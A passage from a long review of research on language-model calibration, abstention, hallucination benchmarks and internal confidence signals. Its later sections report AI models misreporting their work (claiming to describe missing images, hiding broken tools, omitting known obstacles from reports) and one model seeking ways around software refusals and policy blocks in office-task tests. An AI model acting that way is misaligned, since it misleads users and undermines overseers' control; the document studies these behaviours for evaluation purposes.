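Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, therefore compared the wording of each claim with how consistently the model made it. They tested 16 models on ten datasets. For each response, they sampled 20 more from the same model and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge what share supported each claim. Gemini also rated how decisively the original response had worded the claim, from 0 to 1. The score is:

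faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − consistency|

If a model's wording conveys 0.9 confidence in a claim but only 40% of its other responses agree with that claim, the gap is 0.5. The final score weights every level of consistency equally, so that questions the model always answers consistently do not dominate.

When the prompt did not mention uncertainty, the models' average scores ran from 0.36 to 0.54. A model that states everything as certain scores 0.5 under the formula, because the gap averages one half. The models came close to doing this, often using no hedges at all even when their answers varied widely. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the averages somewhat, to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each dataset. The exact wording of the request mattered little.

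Liu and colleagues tested two recent methods for improving calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Both made the models' hedging less faithful, with faithfulness scores falling from above 0.5 to between 0.10 and 0.29 in all four models. An older method, temperature scaling, had mixed effects.

The paper's remedy, also called MetaFaith, is a system prompt that describes the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Prompts with the hedging advice but without the description reached about 0.69, so most of the gain came from the hedging advice. In 83% of comparisons, human annotators preferred MetaFaith's responses to those from a simple request to hedge.

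A model that sounded exactly half-sure about everything would also score 0.75, since its gap would average one quarter. Some of the improvement could therefore come from hedging everything more, which the score alone can't rule out. At least under the simpler prompts, Liu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between decisiveness and consistency.

A consistent answer can also be false. If a model gives the same false birthday in all 21 responses, confident wording is faithful because it honestly reflects the model's own behaviour, but it still misleads the user.

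### How the prompt changes the result

Researchers disagree over whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal. Tian and colleagues favoured stated confidence, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probability better for less common questions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that part of the disagreement may come from the text that precedes the answer when researchers measure its token probability.

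Kim and Kang ran five open models on four question-answering datasets, which gave 20 combinations. Each model gave a short answer and a probability. They then held the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and remeasured the answer's token probability in different contexts. In the bare context, the answer followed only the question and the word "Answer:". In the original context, it followed the full prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability.

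| Average over 20 combinations | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, original context | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than token probability measured in the bare context, but a lower one than token probability measured in the original context, even though the answers are the same. The signal with the higher AUROC changed with the context in 8 of the 20 combinations, by a margin that the statistical intervals support. Average calibration error is nearly equal across contexts because large increases and decreases offset each other. The average token probability rose from 0.149 to 0.732, so most models went from underconfident to overconfident.

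Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short answer, probably because chat models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so they are unlikely to open with a one-word answer even when it is right. The effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. It was much weaker when the models chose a lettered option, and in that format, which signal was better never changed. Developers who want a model to abstain below some token probability should therefore set the threshold with the product's own prompt.

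Kim and Kang tested stated confidence by supplying an answer and asking the model only for the probability that the answer was correct. The correct answer received just 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong one. It received more in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with a more standard one raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the average difference between correct and wrong answers. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one.

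*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three tests for this kind of weakness. Confidence should stay the same when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning (robustness) and when the answer is reworded in the same way (stability). It should change when the answer's meaning changes (sensitivity). Robustness and stability are each scored as 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across rewordings, so a score of 1 means that rewording has no effect.

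A simulation by Xia and colleagues shows why the usual measures miss the third property. They gave each question a difficulty and built an estimator that reports the chance of success on that question without using the answer. Its calibration error of 0.01 and AUROC of 0.83 both look good, but its sensitivity was zero because it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. The AUROC is high only because right answers are more common on easy questions.

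Xia and colleagues then tested five ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence, on nine models. Methods that did well on calibration or AUROC often gave estimates that shifted when the prompt changed, or that failed to shift when the answer changed. The second weakness is serious when a model has given two different answers to one question, for instance before and after a correction, because confidence that reflects only the question's difficulty can't help a user choose between them.

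### Questions with no good answer

All the experiments so far measure how sure a model is of an answer it has given, but sometimes a model should not give one. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. They count a response as an abstention when the model declines to give a definitive answer. For example, if a user asks how long a train journey takes without naming the destination, the model should point out that the destination is missing.

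Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining to answer. Additional training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it, reducing abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where developers train these models most heavily.

This seems to conflict with the results on reasoning and calibration. Tao and colleagues found that reasoning mode improved confidence estimates, and GPT-5 did better on ConfidenceBench when its reasoning effort was set above the lowest level. But those tests require a confidence rating with each answer, and every question has a correct option. Training on problems that all have solutions could easily teach a model to keep looking for one, even if it has to supply a missing detail. A model may then rate its answers sensibly and still answer when it should decline. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is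 to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so.

### AA-Omniscience and its scores

AbstentionBench covers questions that nobody could properly answer as asked. More often, a question has a definite answer that the model does not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for this case, built by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative sources, and each has a short, exact answer. The models have no tools, and the prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong.

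Another model sorts the replies into right, wrong, partly right and not attempted. A reply is partly right if it is accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" where the answer is 24.8. Three scores follow:

accuracy = right ÷ all questions

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The prompt does not state this penalty, whereas the open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues do.

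At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were more accurate, at 39% each, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, with a hallucination rate of 26%. Jackson and colleagues point out that a program refusing every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions.

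Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. It has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so most models score lower than on the original. Scores on the public and private questions are almost identical across 86 models, which suggests that models have not simply memorised the published ones. The top score is still much higher than before. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 at its Max setting has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67.

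The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the 21% it did not get right, even though this model had the best net score and was instructed to abstain when unsure. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the true share is between 51% and 63%.

Of every 91 questions the model answered rightly or wrongly, it got 12 wrong, which is about 13% rather than half. The hallucination rate covers only the questions for which the model lacks the right answer, and a user usually can't tell which those are.

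Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. They therefore answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly, a third of Fable's share or less. They also knew less, or declined more questions that they could have answered. Neither has one of the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither can have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, so a low rate does not show that a model has wide knowledge.

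The better choice depends on how serious an error would be. The table below compares Fable with a hypothetical model that has 60% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Net score | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 43 |
| Hypothetical cautious model | 60 | 1.6 | 38.4 | 58.4 | 55.2 |

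Fable wins when the penalty is one point per error, but the cautious model wins when it is three points, and would do so with any accuracy above about 49%. The three-point comparison is slightly unfair to Fable, which might have abstained more if the prompt had stated the higher penalty.

The hallucination rate is also a flawed target because it can rise when a model answers more questions correctly. Suppose that, in every hundred questions, Fable correctly answered one that it had previously declined. Its errors would stay at 12, but the number of questions it did not get right would fall to 20, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of the company's widely used overall index on accuracy on this benchmark, and another 5% on 1 minus the hallucination rate. The extra right answer would add 0.10 points to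 Fable's index score through accuracy and subtract 0.14 through the hallucination rate. The index takes abstention into account, as Kalai and colleagues asked main rankings to do, but the number of wrong answers per hundred questions would be a safer measure.

### What short questions leave out

Most of these tests use short questions with one right answer, which are easy to grade but leave out much of what people ask for. A summary of a long report may contain thirty claims, some copied from the text and some inferred, and a single confidence percentage would not show readers which claims to check. Liu and colleagues scored each claim separately, but they capped responses at 250 tokens.

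The tests also include instructions that users rarely give. ConfidenceBench requires models to state their confidence as a percentage, and AA-Omniscience instructs them to abstain when unsure. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers may partly reflect how a model follows instructions rather than how uncertain it is. When Liu and colleagues said nothing about uncertainty, which is the condition closest to ordinary use, the models mostly sounded certain whether or not their answers were consistent. Good calibration on request is therefore weak evidence that a model will volunteer its doubts.

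The main results also don't cover what happens after the first answer. Kim and Kang, like ffrench-Constant and colleagues, say they did not test conversations of several turns, so these experiments can't show whether a model becomes less confident when a user tells it it is wrong.

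## Measurements inside the network: what the model registers and what it says

When a model sounds sure of a wrong answer, it may have no internal signal that distinguishes that answer from a right one, or it may have a usable signal that its wording doesn't reflect. Tests of wording can't separate these explanations because they measure only the output. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct, because training could connect an existing signal to what the model says, but a model without one needs a source or an outside check.

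### Reading and changing a model's state

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations for every token, often several thousand of them. To build a linear probe, researchers record activations on questions where they know whether the model answered correctly, then find the weighted sum of the activations that best predicts correctness. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness. The weights define a direction, and the sum shows how far the activations lie along it.

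A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. In activation steering, they might subtract the average activations for low-confidence replies from the average for high-confidence replies, then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it runs. If the model then states higher confidence, that difference affects what it says.

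### Accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, searched the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B for information about each model's accuracy and its stated confidence, using the MATH, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA datasets. One probe predicted how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts, from activations recorded when the prompt did not mention confidence. Another predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without answering.

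In Qwen2.5-7B, the two probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on test questions. But their directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The model therefore encoded a fairly good estimate of its chance of being right, but along a different direction from the confidence it stated.

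Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near zero, so a value near zero here suggests that the signals are unrelated, not opposed. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each signal, in case a single pair had missed a link, and found them nearly as far apart as random sets. The angle still doesn't measure how badly stated confidence tracks accuracy, because perpendicular probes can give correlated readings if the activations along their directions vary together.

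Steering along the confidence direction raised Llama's average stated confidence on MATH from 45% to 86% with the strongest positive push and lowered it to 18% with the strongest negative one. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose a push for each question, so that the stated confidence would match the internal estimate. Expected calibration error on MATH fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. They describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but these figures range from about a threefold to an elevenfold improvement.

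This shows that the words can be made to match the probe's estimate, though the researchers' software did the matching and they had trained the probe on graded answers. A developer with such a probe could display its numerical estimate directly.

Miao and Ungar also report that the cosine between the average confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its chances, but fell as low as −0.63 when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They suggest that the effort of solving the problem inflates confidence. This seems doubtful, because the combined prompt asks for the rating first and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the change.

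### When a model forms its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a model works out the confidence percentage it states only when asked for it. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, and repeated the main tests with Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. Models process text in order, so the activations at the line break cannot reflect the later request. Steering at the line break still changed the rating, while steering one token later did not. When the researchers copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Blocking the model's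 attention to the question and answer when it gave the rating had no more effect than a control. The model seems to form most of its confidence as it finishes the answer, then retrieve it when giving the rating.

Gemma's stated confidence reflects more than token probability. Six measures based on token probability explained 10% of its variation, while the line-break activations explained 38%. Despite this extra information, stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

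Kumaran and colleagues call this "sophisticated self-evaluation", which is hard to reconcile with stated confidence that is unrelated to accuracy. The results may differ partly because the models in Kumaran and colleagues' study rated an answer already given, while Miao and Ungar's rated their chances of being correct before answering. A model may have more information to use once it has an answer to assess.

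### Whether the signal changes what a model does

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test and later added an option to abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. With the extra option, it abstained on 56.6% of questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its token probabilities from the first round were a much better predictor of when it would abstain than question difficulty was.

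The model did not use this signal very well, though. Out of 1,000 questions, it declined about 340 that it would have got right, assuming its answers would otherwise have stayed the same. That was roughly 60% of all the questions it declined. A simple cutoff on its token probabilities should have done much better, since they separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. The prompt may partly explain the poor result, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option when all of them had one.

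Steering gave more direct evidence. Gemma 3 27B abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when steered most strongly towards high confidence. The researchers built the steering direction by comparing confidence in the best answer with confidence in the abstain option, so some of the effect may come from making that option less likely, without any change in how sure the model was of its answer.

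An internal signal can also be present when a model approves its own mistake. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma its earlier answers and asked whether they were correct. Gemma approved 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, a probe at the line break predicted which ones Gemma would approve with an AUROC of 0.958, against 0.715 for the best combination of outward signals. But predicting whether Gemma would approve an answer is easier than predicting whether the answer was right. When Gemma did change a wrong answer, the probe only weakly predicted whether the new one would be right (AUROC 0.614).

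### How a familiar name can trigger a false answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a more specific mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", components that tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They traced how the features affected one another, then checked the result by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

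When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find a record of him. The "can't answer" features behind this reply seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". Strengthening the known-name features in the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport.

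The same mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer, which suggests that it had answered because it recognised the name.

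In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in a base model's activations that separate known from unknown names. Steering the chat version along these directions made it refuse questions about known people or invent facts about unknown ones. Post-training therefore probably adapted a mechanism that the base model already had.

These circuits explain only some of the model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also needed unusually strong interventions, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

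### Errors that look like knowledge

The Karpathy example suggests that a false answer can resemble a remembered fact inside the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, using 12,293 factual prompts on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. One of their examples is completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong but draws on a real association between Obama and Chicago.

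To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the model's access to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. A large change meant that the error depended on an association with the name. For Llama, existing detection methods had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 when distinguishing right answers from errors that did not depend on such an association. For errors that did, the AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

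Association errors were also more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular group and 1% of those about the least popular. Internal signals may therefore be weakest on the subjects people ask about most. Since a model can hardly report a difference that its activations barely contain, this is good evidence that models sometimes lack a usable signal.

### Components that raise confidence

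Other parts of the network may raise stated confidence regardless of the answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao and colleagues studied wrong answers that Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had rated with high confidence. They replaced each with the correct answer and compared the activations, focusing on cases where the change lowered the model's confidence.

A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for much of the inflated confidence. Cutting 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74–79% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. Nearly the same components mattered on different datasets. In further tests, they responded to whichever answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was right. The inflated confidence therefore looks more like a default towards high numbers than a judgement about the answer.

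Steering against these components reduced Qwen's calibration error on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111. For Llama, moderate steering reduced it from 0.570 to 0.063, and slightly stronger steering reduced it to 0.020. The stronger steering also worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161, which suggests that Llama's average confidence matched its accuracy better but its confidence was worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Gains on MMLU were smaller. A check on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found a similar group of components.

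### How much is really hidden

Information that a probe can read may also be visible in the model's output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", which was smaller when the conclusion was invalid, did almost as well, at 0.89. Requiring a larger gap before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe.

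In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008. The task concerns logic rather than the model's confidence in its own answers, but the result shows why researchers need to compare a probe with the output scores as well as the final words. If those scores already contain the information, the model has a badly placed threshold rather than a hidden belief.

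The same caution applies to forecasting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. But the two had almost identical AUROCs (0.756 and 0.758), so adjusting the stated probabilities might have worked just as well. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* predicted in advance that an internal signal would be better calibrated than stated confidence, but the prediction failed.

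Other comparisons favour the internal signal more clearly. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe improved both calibration and AUROC in two reasoning models. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), on clear images, a 2-billion-parameter model's stated confidence detected errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.49), while its internal confidence reached 0.92. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes detected corrupted intermediate steps, while stated confidence depended on whether the final answer looked plausible.

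A probe can also succeed by picking up features of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers that used only such features, including wording, year and topic. On 784 questions put to Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for correctness was at most about 3 percentage points better, within the noise. All 147 of the model's refusals were on questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, and nearly all such questions named a year, so the model was apparently responding to the date rather than to a general sense of ignorance. The signal was much stronger in Llama 3.2 3B, where probes beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 percentage points on two other datasets.

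In Kazei's experiments, steering Qwen towards refusal made it open most of its wrong answers with refusal-like wording, but only about a third became actual refusals. Forcing the model to start with those words, without steering its activations, worked just as often. Steering can therefore change how a reply begins without making the model better at recognising what it knows.

Almost all of these results come from open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the activations. Miao and Ungar leave open whether their findings hold for larger models. It would be unwise to assume that they do, because the results vary so much even between small models.

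### Whether a model registers a missing source

Most of these signals concern recalled facts or the quality of an answer, and they may not indicate whether the model has opened a source. In the example of the newspaper link, recognising the newspaper's name might suppress the model's "can't answer" response even though it never opened the page. The conversation showed that no article had loaded, but these experiments don't test whether a network registers that absence or uses it when it writes "I have read the page".

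The closest evidence comes from models that process images. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied replies that appear to describe an image but may not depend on it. They asked each question with and without the image. They labelled the reply to the real image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, and "non-mirage" if the model said it could not answer when the image was missing.

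On pairs of replies to near-identical questions, a simple probe identified the label 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for Qwen3-32B-VL, against 50% for guessing. Probes that compared both replies in a pair reached 92% and 77%, but a user normally has only one reply. The labels are also indirect, since a model may use an image properly and still give the answer it would have guessed.

More importantly, every reply in the probe data came from a model that had the image. The probes are therefore evidence about whether the model relied on a source it had been given, not about whether it registers that a source is missing.

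## Controlled tests with missing files, no web access and outdated knowledge

It is hard to tell from a model's activations whether it has used an image, but testers can avoid this problem by withholding the image. If a user asks about a chart without attaching one, any reply that describes the chart falsely claims access to it. The same method works with a missing file or a search tool that returns only errors. Testers know exactly what the model lacked, so they only have to count the replies that acknowledge it.

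### Questions about a missing image

Developers publish many of these results in system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in safety tests. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. OpenAI removed all the images and gave the questions to o3 and its successor, gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The honest response was to point out that the image was missing and ask for it. OpenAI classified 87% of o3's replies as deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's.

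OpenAI calls a reply deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, so the label doesn't depend on intent. The company ran similar tests with broken browsing tools and with coding tasks that the model could not finish, for example because it lacked network access. It also used AbstentionBench, the set of unanswerable and badly posed questions from Kirichenko and colleagues. For that benchmark, the table gives the share of cases in which the model should have abstained but did not.

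| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing chart image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |

Much of the improvement probably comes from training on the same kinds of task. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on requests with missing content, disabled tools and impossible coding tasks, rewarding it for admitting that it could not do them. The low rates show that a model can learn to report these limits, but they are weaker evidence about limits it was not trained on. AbstentionBench may be a better test of how far this behaviour extends to other tasks, because another group wrote it, and the gain there was small. But its questions are also harder to recognise as unanswerable, so some of the difference is unrelated to training.

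o3 did worst on the missing image, which a person would find the easiest to notice. One possible reason is that a broken tool usually leaves an error message in the conversation, while a missing image leaves nothing. The model has to notice an absence. If nearly every chart question in its training came with a chart, it would have had little reason to learn to check.

### When the search tool fails

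OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later version of the broken-tool test. The model gets a task that would normally need a web search, but search is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the final message fails to acknowledge this. An honest model could decline the task, or answer from memory and say that the search did not work. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing search in 77.8% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%.

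These figures do not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol was less honest than o3, whose figure was 61% in 2025. The new test fails a model for not mentioning the missing search, even if its answer is right. It also tests the model without the instructions that OpenAI adds in its own products to prevent this kind of deception. ChatGPT users should therefore encounter the problem less often than in the test, but developers who build on the model directly may have to write equivalent instructions.

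The size of the improvement is uncertain too. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 10 times Astra's in the original version of the test, and nearly 50 times Astra's after OpenAI slightly updated the test in September 2026. When one rate is as low as 1.6%, a few extra failures change the ratio a lot, so the rates themselves are more useful. Other models in the GPT-6 family improved by less. GPT-6 Sol's failure rate was nearly 16 times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which would put it at about 5%. The smaller GPT-6 Luna's rate was nearly three times lower than its predecessor's.

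More time did not lower Astra's failure rate. OpenAI repeated the test with a simulated clock and gave the model time budgets from four minutes to a year. The failure rate stayed between 2.5% and 3.3%, above the 1.6% at the highest reasoning setting.

Suppose people ask 10,000 questions that need a search, and the search fails on 100 of them. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, 78 people would get a reply that doesn't mention the failure, compared with about two at Astra's rate. Some of those replies would still be right, but readers couldn't tell from them that the model had answered from memory.

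The gain looks smaller in broader tests of what models claim about themselves. OpenAI reports on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its capabilities and affordances, meaning what it can do in the current setting. On an internal hallucination benchmark listed on the same page, Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. That is about the same ratio, although OpenAI does not say that the two results come from one test.

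### Obstacles left out of the final report

A model can also mislead a user without writing anything false. Suppose an agent has to add up a company's sales from four quarterly files, but the third is missing. It totals the other three and replies that it has compiled the sales figures. A user who doesn't know about the missing file will probably assume the total covers the full year. The omission may be harder to catch than an invented third-quarter figure, because every number in the reply is correct.

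In two tests, OpenAI's new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file more often than GPT-6 Astra did, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). Added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". In a commentary on that card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's summary that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit "known obstacles" from their reports.

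An instruction can't supply a missing file or identify which file is missing. If instructions alone make a model report more obstacles, in many cases it must already have had what it needed to report them. These omissions therefore look more like a failure to pass on information than a failure to notice it. They also show that a developer's models can become less candid within a few months of becoming more so, even while they improve at other things.

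Besides admitting or hiding a barrier, a model can look for a way around it. OpenAI tested this with simulated office tasks in which the software refuses access or warns that a policy forbids the action. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. A model that does this might still describe its actions accurately, so a low rate on the broken-search test does not guarantee that it will stop when it lacks permission.

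### Error rates with browsing on and off

A model with a working browser can look up facts it never learned. OpenAI measured factual errors in long answers using prompts from two public benchmarks. LongFact asks for detailed replies about concepts or particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore asks for biographies. OpenAI had one copy of o3 list the factual claims in each reply and another copy check them on the web in groups of ten.

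In OpenAI's tests with browsing off, error rates varied widely by subject. On LongFact's concept questions, 5.9% of o3's claims were wrong, compared with 1.1% for gpt-5-thinking. The rates were 7.9% and 1.4% on its object questions, and 24.2% and 3.7% on biographies. At those rates, a biography with 30 claims would contain about seven errors from o3 and one from gpt-5-thinking. Biographies are full of dates, places and job titles that a model can't work out from a pattern, so Kalai and colleagues' theory would predict more errors there.

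With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking again made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. The gap was similar in both settings, which suggests that the newer model's advantage came mainly from greater knowledge or more cautious claims rather than better searching.

OpenAI also checked replies to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. The share of claims containing an error was 65% smaller for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and 78% fewer replies had at least one major error. The reductions were smaller for the faster model, gpt-5-main, at 26% and 44% compared with GPT-4o. These figures are somewhat uncertain because people who judged a set of the same claims agreed with the automatic grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people had.

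The benchmark and ChatGPT rates come from different prompts, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of browsing. The tests also count only false statements about the world. A reply with no factual errors can still include a false claim that the model looked something up, and a grader that checks facts against the web would not catch it.

### Why a model can't easily tell its own cutoff

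Browsing is also the usual remedy for outdated knowledge. Without it, a model needs a rough estimate of its knowledge cutoff to warn users that its information may be out of date. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Grok-4 and GPT-OSS-120B for their cutoffs, both gave dates that were too early by a year or more.

One reason is that training data contains relatively little text about the last months before the cutoff. Suppose the web will eventually hold 100 articles about a typical month, of which 30 exist by the end of that month, 60 after half a year and all 100 after two years. A developer who collects text at the end of December 2025 gets all 100 articles about December 2023, 60 about June 2025 and only 30 about December 2025. If the model places its cutoff at the point where coverage drops to half, it will give August 2025, which is four months too early.

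The web data collected for a new model also contains years of articles, manuals and pasted conversations in which older assistants give their own cutoffs, but very little about the new model itself. GPT-OSS-120B may have answered September 2021 because it was repeating what AI assistants usually say when asked for their cutoff. That was the cutoff of the early versions of ChatGPT, and people copied it into a great many web pages.

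Developers can correct this in post-training by teaching the model its official cutoff date. But this doesn't teach the model how old each piece of its information is, so it can state its cutoff correctly and then quote an old safety limit as if it were current.

### What today's date adds

A model has no clock, so it has to guess the date unless someone includes it in the input. The natural mistake is to assume that no time has passed since the training data ended. Suppose a company releases a model six months after its training cutoff, and people use it evenly over the next 18 months. On average, they use it 15 months after the cutoff, so a model with no other information should assume that more than a year has passed.

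How much outdated knowledge matters depends on how often the fact changes. If a government post changes hands at random once every four years on average, the chance of at least one change in t years is 1 − e^(−t/4). Fifteen months after a model's training data ends, that chance is 27%, so an honest answer would name the last known holder and add that someone else may have the job by now. For a fact that changes once every 50 years on average, the chance is 2.5%, and a warning would usually be unnecessary.

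Giving the model the date improves its estimate. The chance that the post has changed hands is 12% on the day of release and 39% two years after the cutoff. But the model still has to recognise that this kind of fact changes, and the date doesn't reveal who holds the post now. This is why Anthropic has sometimes written particular events into Claude's system prompt, such as the inauguration that Willison reported.

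The refusals by Claude Sonnet 4 and Kazei's small Qwen model suggest that some models respond strongly to dates in the question. But people seldom mention a date. "What is the legal limit for lead exposure?" contains no year, so there is no obvious cue that a model's answer may be out of date, as Llama 3.1 70B's answer on lead was.

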